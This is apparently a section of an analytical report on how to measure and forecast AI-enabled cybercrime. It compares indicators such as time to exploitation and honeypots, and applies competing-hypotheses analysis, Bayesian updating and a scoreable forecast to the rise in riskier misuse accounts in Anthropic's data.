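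A better measure is the share of flaws that attackers exploit within 30 days of disclosure, counting only flaws disclosed at least 30 days ago. This compares flaws from every year over the same length of time. It still depends on when security companies notice the first attack, so better detection will make attackers look faster.

Defenders' use of AI affects this measure too. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that October 2026 brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". If companies disclose 1,000 flaws in one half-year and attackers exploit 20 of them within 30 days, the share is 2%. If defenders then use AI to raise disclosures to 5,000 in the next half-year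 and attackers exploit 50 within 30 days, the share falls to 1%, but the number of exploited flaws is two and a half times as large. Analysts should therefore report both the share and the number of flaws exploited within 30 days.

More discovery can also shorten the average time. Defenders may find flaws that attackers have been using for months, which adds negative numbers to the average. Attackers can also learn where to look from the published fixes, as in the Firefox experiment. Analysts could separate some of these effects by following a fixed list of widely used products and recording who found each flaw and how.

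Faster exploitation doesn't always mean more harm. In Verizon's data, the typical organization took 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. If attackers cut the time they take to exploit a flaw from 60 days to two, that organization becomes vulnerable, but a further cut to 12 hours hardly changes its position. That further cut could matter a great deal for Firefox, which now has weekly updates.

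### Comparing the indicators

| Indicator | Fixed method | Independence from AI companies' enforcement | Link to harm | Lead over harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests of open-weight models | Good, if testers keep old tasks and budgets | High | Plausible | Months, in theory |
| Trials with novices | Good, if repeated with the same tasks | High | Plausible, and the most direct measure of diffusion | Months, in theory |
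| Downloads of attack agents | Poor, because products keep changing | High | Weak, because defenders use them too | Unclear |
| Criminal market prices | Poor, because goods vary | Fairly high, though bans raise the price of stolen AI accounts | Plausible if sales are known too | Weeks or months, in theory |
| Honeypots that look for agents | Good, if some decoys stay unchanged | High | Direct, but only for attacks on exposed machines | Short |
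| Time to exploitation | Good only with a fixed window and product list | High, but depends on security companies | Direct | Short or none |

The indicators that offer the most warning have the weakest connection to actual crime. AISI and Epoch AI did not compare their scores with later attacks, and the biology trials measured performance on set tasks, so their value as warnings is plausible but unproven. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders. Time to exploitation, by contrast, is based on real attacks, so it can't change until they begin. Honeypots have a better record than most indicators because they recorded a fall in denial-of-service attacks after police action, but those attacks were already under way. Decoys designed to detect AI agents would need to be validated separately.

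Repeated cyber tests on the best downloadable models are probably the best choice for someone who can follow only one of these indicators. Each attempt costs little, and the tests cover models whose users AI companies can't see. Their main weakness is that they depend on organizations such as AISI to keep running them. Trials with novices would be better evidence of diffusion, but each takes months and hundreds of people.

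Black October alone does not show that the capability tests can predict attacks, even though it came about two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, because disclosing a flaw is different from exploiting it. Lambert describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialize, but his best guess is that many more people are now working to find and patch flaws. A fair check would compare how many organizations attackers broke into through newly disclosed flaws in the months before and after August 2026, allowing for the larger number of flaws. Even a clear rise would provide only one measurement of the delay between a jump in open-weight models' capabilities and harm to victims, and the delay after the next jump could be longer or close to zero.

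## Weighing the explanations and making a forecast

Tests of AI models can indicate what attackers may soon be able to do, but they don't show why the share of riskier accounts in Anthropic's data rose from 33% to 56%. To find out why, an analyst has to test all five explanations (diffusion, detection, rules, turnover and chance) against the same evidence. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a method for intelligence analysts to do this. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Most people instead choose the explanation they find most likely and look for support. They usually find plenty, because much of the evidence also fits the other explanations.

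Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to choose between explanations. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but the temperature is of little help in deciding which illness the patient has.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Diffusion | Better detection of riskier users | Changed rules or reporting | Turnover | Chance | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
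| Number of cyber-misuse accounts | Up | Up | Up or down | Up or down | Small change | Weakly |
| Share of riskier accounts | Usually up, but down if many minor offenders join | Up | Up or down | Up or down | Small change | Only against chance |
| Mix of techniques | Less skilled users do more work inside networks | More of what the new detector looks for | More of what the new rules cover | More of what the newcomers already did | Small change | Weakly, unless users' earlier skill is known |
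| Success rate of appeals | Little change | Depends on the detector's false positives | May change with the types of bans | Little change | Small change | Weakly |
| Results by detection method | Riskier accounts up under every method | Up mainly under the improved method | Up mainly in the categories affected | Up under every method | No consistent pattern | Yes, for detection |
| Other AI companies | Similar rise | No change | No change | Fall, if users moved from there | No change | Yes, if their own methods stayed the same |
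| Outside data | More victims or more capable amateurs, perhaps after a delay | No change | No change | No change, if the newcomers were already attacking | No change | Yes, but slowly |

Once chance is excluded, a rise in the share of riskier accounts, the figure that makes the headlines, fits all four remaining explanations, so it can't identify the cause. The last three rows are more useful, though none is enough alone. For example, comparing detection methods can't distinguish diffusion from turnover, because both would raise the number of riskier accounts whichever method Anthropic used.

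The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) objects that such a table leaves out how plausible each explanation was to begin with. The report recommends that analysts learn to use probabilities, which are also less vague than words like "likely" and "rarely".

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule combines an explanation's initial plausibility with the evidence. As Morey, in *Odds and probabilities using BayesFactor*, states it,

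posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. In simple cases, the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3 (a probability of 25%) on the claim that diffusion caused more than half of Anthropic's rise. Guru and colleagues then report that more low- and mid-skilled users were asking for help during live operations. The analyst thinks there was a 90% chance of such a report if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, since a better classifier would also find more of these users. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.

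The second piece of evidence is the study of cybercrime forums, which found that unskilled members got little benefit from AI coding tools. The analyst puts the probability of this finding at 30% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, a ratio of 1/2.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Anthropic's study | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Forum study | 1/2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

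The result depends heavily on the prior because the two pieces of evidence together multiply the odds by only 1.5. Someone who started at 10% would end at 14%, and someone who started at 50% would end at 60%. Reporting that whole range is more honest than reporting 33% alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two ratios was reasonable because the forum researchers did not use Anthropic's data. Multiplying ratios from sources that share an origin gives a badly wrong result.

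Verizon writes in its executive summary that attackers are "demonstrably" using AI at different stages of their attacks, and gives a median of 15 techniques per attacker. The data came from accounts that Anthropic banned, but the summary does not name Anthropic. TechTarget, a technology news site, mentions Verizon's collaboration with Anthropic but reports that attackers used AI across 15 techniques. That figure is the median per attacker, and the 832 accounts together used 482 techniques.

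Anthropic's study, Anthropic's shorter summary, Verizon's report, its executive summary and TechTarget's article all describe the same set of accounts. If the analyst mistakenly counts each as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and the probability rises from 25% to 99%. Adding the forum study lowers it only to 98%.

The analyst should assess the likelihood ratio for a second source given what the first source reported. After reading Anthropic's study, the analyst should expect Verizon to describe the accounts in much the same way whether or not diffusion caused the rise, so Verizon's ratio is close to 1. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report tests for adulterated honey, suggests that a cautious approach is to include only one of any findings that may be strongly correlated.

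Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak medical test eventually gives a reliable diagnosis if the results are independent given the patient's true condition. Results from the same classifier don't meet this requirement, because a classifier that scores some behavior too highly will do so in the next thousand accounts as well.

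Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is a partial exception. It includes newer cases, so its ratio should differ somewhat from 1, but the same company found the cases and chose them because they were notable.

### Explaining the rise from 33% to 56%

Chance is a poor explanation because a rise of 22.6 percentage points is too large to be luck, even if many of the accounts belonged to the same groups. The other four explanations are still possible. Heuer distinguishes disproved explanations from unproven ones and advises analysts to keep the unproven ones, because analysts who discard them stop looking for evidence that might support them. Better detection is unproven. Nobody has published an estimate of its effect, but that doesn't mean the effect was small.

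Most of the published evidence falls in the table's weaker rows. The number of accounts was growing, which fits both diffusion and better detection. The success rate of appeals barely changed during 2025, but it covers all of Anthropic's bans, few of which were probably for cyber misuse. Outside evidence is mixed, as exploiting software flaws became a more common way into companies while phishing's share stayed flat.

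Several mixtures of causes would therefore fit, and the next table gives three. The first column of numbers follows from assuming that riskier accounts became 1.25, 1.5 or 2 times as likely to enter the data, relative to other accounts. The split between the remaining two columns is invented.

| Mixture | Detection and rules | More skilled criminals arriving | Less skilled people doing more with AI | Total rise |
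|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly diffusion | 5.5 points | 3.1 | 14.0 | 22.6 |
| No dominant cause | 10.1 points | 6.2 | 6.3 | 22.6 |
| Mostly detection | 17.1 points | 3.5 | 2.0 | 22.6 |

Diffusion probably caused some of the rise. Anthropic's investigators saw less-skilled people working inside victims' networks, and coding agents improved greatly during the year. But the published figures can't show that diffusion caused most of the rise, or even more of it than turnover did.

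Three unpublished sets of figures would do the most to settle the question:

- The number of accounts and the average risk score in each half. Anthropic must already have the counts, since it needed them to calculate the percentages. Together, the counts and averages would show whether riskier accounts had multiplied and how far typical scores had moved.
- Results by detection method. Guru and colleagues write that automated safeguards and human investigators both contributed accounts. If the riskier share rose only among the accounts that classifiers found, better classifiers would be the likely cause. A similar rise among cases that began with outside tips would be hard to explain that way.
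- Old cases rescored with the current classifiers. If the first half's share came out at 45% instead of 33.5%, about half of the rise would disappear.

Results like these could easily be five times as likely under one explanation as under the other. An analyst who gives diffusion a 33% probability would raise it to 71% if the results favored diffusion by that ratio, and lower it to 9% if they favored the alternative. Reading another dozen articles about the same 832 accounts would barely change the analyst's estimate.

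### A forecast that can be scored

People can also test their judgement by predicting the next figure, but only if they decide beforehand what will count as correct. The National Research Council lists ambiguous forecasts among the causes of overconfidence, because forecasters interpret them in their own favour.

A forecast about published data needs a rule for what happens if nobody publishes the data. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the official answer was "no". The same could happen to a forecast about misuse if Anthropic stopped publishing risk scores. Rethink Priorities recommends deciding in advance what to do then.

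| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Anthropic report that more than 56.1% of its cyber-misuse accounts scored medium risk or above? |
| Accounts covered | Those banned under the cyber-related parts of the Usage Policy, with enough detail to match to ATT&CK |
| Window | Bans from January 1 to June 30, 2027 |
| Source | Any document that Anthropic publishes by December 31, 2027 |
| New detectors or scoring | Use a figure converted to the methods of the study's second half; cancel the forecast if there is none |
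| No figure published | Cancel the forecast instead of answering "no" |
| Forecast | 60% for "yes"; an 80% chance that the share is between 40% and 80% |

The question begins "Will Anthropic report" because Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require a question's wording to match the conditions that decide it. "Will hackers become more dangerous?" would not meet that requirement, because this figure can't answer it.

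The 60% and the range are judgements, not the output of a model. If a one-time change in rules or detection caused last year's jump, the share should stay near 56%. Further diffusion or more professional criminals could raise it, while an influx of minor offenders or Anthropic's blocking of harmful requests could lower it.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower scores are better. This forecast would score 0.16 if the answer is "yes" and 0.36 if it is "no", while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. Judging a forecaster's skill requires an average over many forecasts, because a single score is weak evidence.

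Anthropic may well not publish a converted figure, and then nobody could score this forecast. Its total number of bans is much more likely to appear on time, since Anthropic had published the first-half total by August 7 in 2025 and by July 23 in 2026. But a forecaster can learn very little about hackers from that total. They could add a question that doesn't depend on Anthropic, such as whether an open-weight model will complete AISI's hardest cyber range.

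### What would count against diffusion

A rise or fall in the published share in the next half-year would be weak evidence about diffusion. Anthropic has been improving its detection of the riskiest users, which could raise the share without any diffusion. AI might also be helping many beginners commit minor offenses, which could lower the share even if diffusion is happening.

A better test is the number of less skilled people who use Claude inside victims' networks per 100,000 active users. If diffusion is continuing at a substantial pace, this rate should rise if the detector stays the same. If the rate does not rise from the second half of 2026 to the first half of 2027, and honeypots and breach investigations also show no increase in attacks by amateurs with AI agents, that would be evidence against continuing diffusion. If these results were three times as likely without continuing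 diffusion as with it, someone who had given it a 50% probability would lower that to 25%.

The flat rate at Anthropic would be much weaker evidence without the outside data, because amateurs may have moved to open-weight models, or Anthropic may have blocked their first requests before the amateurs got into any network.

### Why a line through two points is not enough

Extending the rise as a straight line gives 78.7% for the six months after the study and 101.3% for the six months after that, but a share can't exceed 100%. Assuming instead that the odds keep growing by the same factor gives 76% and then 89%, and never exceeds 100%. Both curves fit the two data points exactly, so the data can't show which is right.

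The perfect fit also leaves no usable measure of uncertainty. Forecasters normally use a trend's past misses to estimate how far it may miss the next figure. A straight line has two coefficients, its level and its slope, and two points determine both, so there are no misses to measure. The standard formula divides the sum of the squared misses by the number of points minus two, which here is zero divided by zero.

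It is possible to calculate the uncertainty due to chance in the two percentages. The straight-line forecast is twice the second share minus the first, so with 416 independent accounts in each half its 95% margin is

1.96 × √((4 × 0.561 × 0.439 + 0.335 × 0.665) / 416) = 0.106

or 10.6 points. That suggests a range of 68% to 89%, but only if the share really is rising in a straight line, which is the assumption most in doubt. If the share jumped once in September 2025 and then stayed flat, the next figure would be near 56%, well outside the range.

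Extrapolation can still be a sensible starting point. The National Research Council cites research in which foreign-policy experts did little better than simple extrapolation from recent events. But a forecaster can't work out from that finding how wide the range around an extrapolated figure should be.

### Acting before the trend is proved

A company deciding whether to improve its defenses can make two mistakes. It can spend money because of a trend that isn't real, or it can ignore one that is. If *C* is the cost of acting, *B* is the loss that acting would prevent if the trend is real, and *P* is the probability that it is real, then acting is worthwhile on average when

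*P* × *B* > *C*

Suppose that fixing software flaws faster would cost a company $50,000 a year and would prevent $200,000 a year in expected losses if amateurs are gaining the ability to break in. The company should pay for the faster fixes if it thinks the probability that amateurs are gaining this ability is above 25%. An executive who insisted on 95% certainty would wrongly reject them whenever the probability was between 25% and 95%.

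Estimating *B* requires knowing how much AI adds to an existing risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the risk first without AI and then with it, and calculates the proportional increase in expected harm. A company that starts from all its losses to hackers, including those that would happen anyway, will overestimate how much the new trend costs it.

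Faster repairs would help whether or not more amateurs are learning to hack. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and attackers can use the rest without AI. Verizon sensibly advises companies to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds more flaws.

Other responses need stronger evidence because they do more harm or harm other people. If Anthropic banned users on weaker suspicion, it would stop some attackers sooner, but more innocent people would lose access to their work. It already reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. Restricting open-weight models would affect researchers and businesses uninvolved in crime, and might be hard to undo. A measure that would cost $90 million, and prevent $100 million of harm if the trend is real, would be worthwhile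 only if the trend is more than 90% likely to be real.

Delay can be costly too. In the first example, a company that waits six months for the next figure saves $25,000. But if the trend is real, it also suffers about $100,000 in avoidable losses, leaving it about $75,000 worse off. Waiting makes more sense when the action is expensive or permanent and the next figure is likely to distinguish between the explanations.

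Because the costs differ, people who agree about the evidence can reasonably act differently. The National Research Council notes that when one analyst predicts a crisis and another does not, the first may understand the situation better or may only be more willing to raise the alarm. Analysts should therefore state the probability separately from the recommendation. For example, a security manager can tell the board that there is a one-in-three chance that amateurs are becoming more dangerous and still ask for the $50,000.
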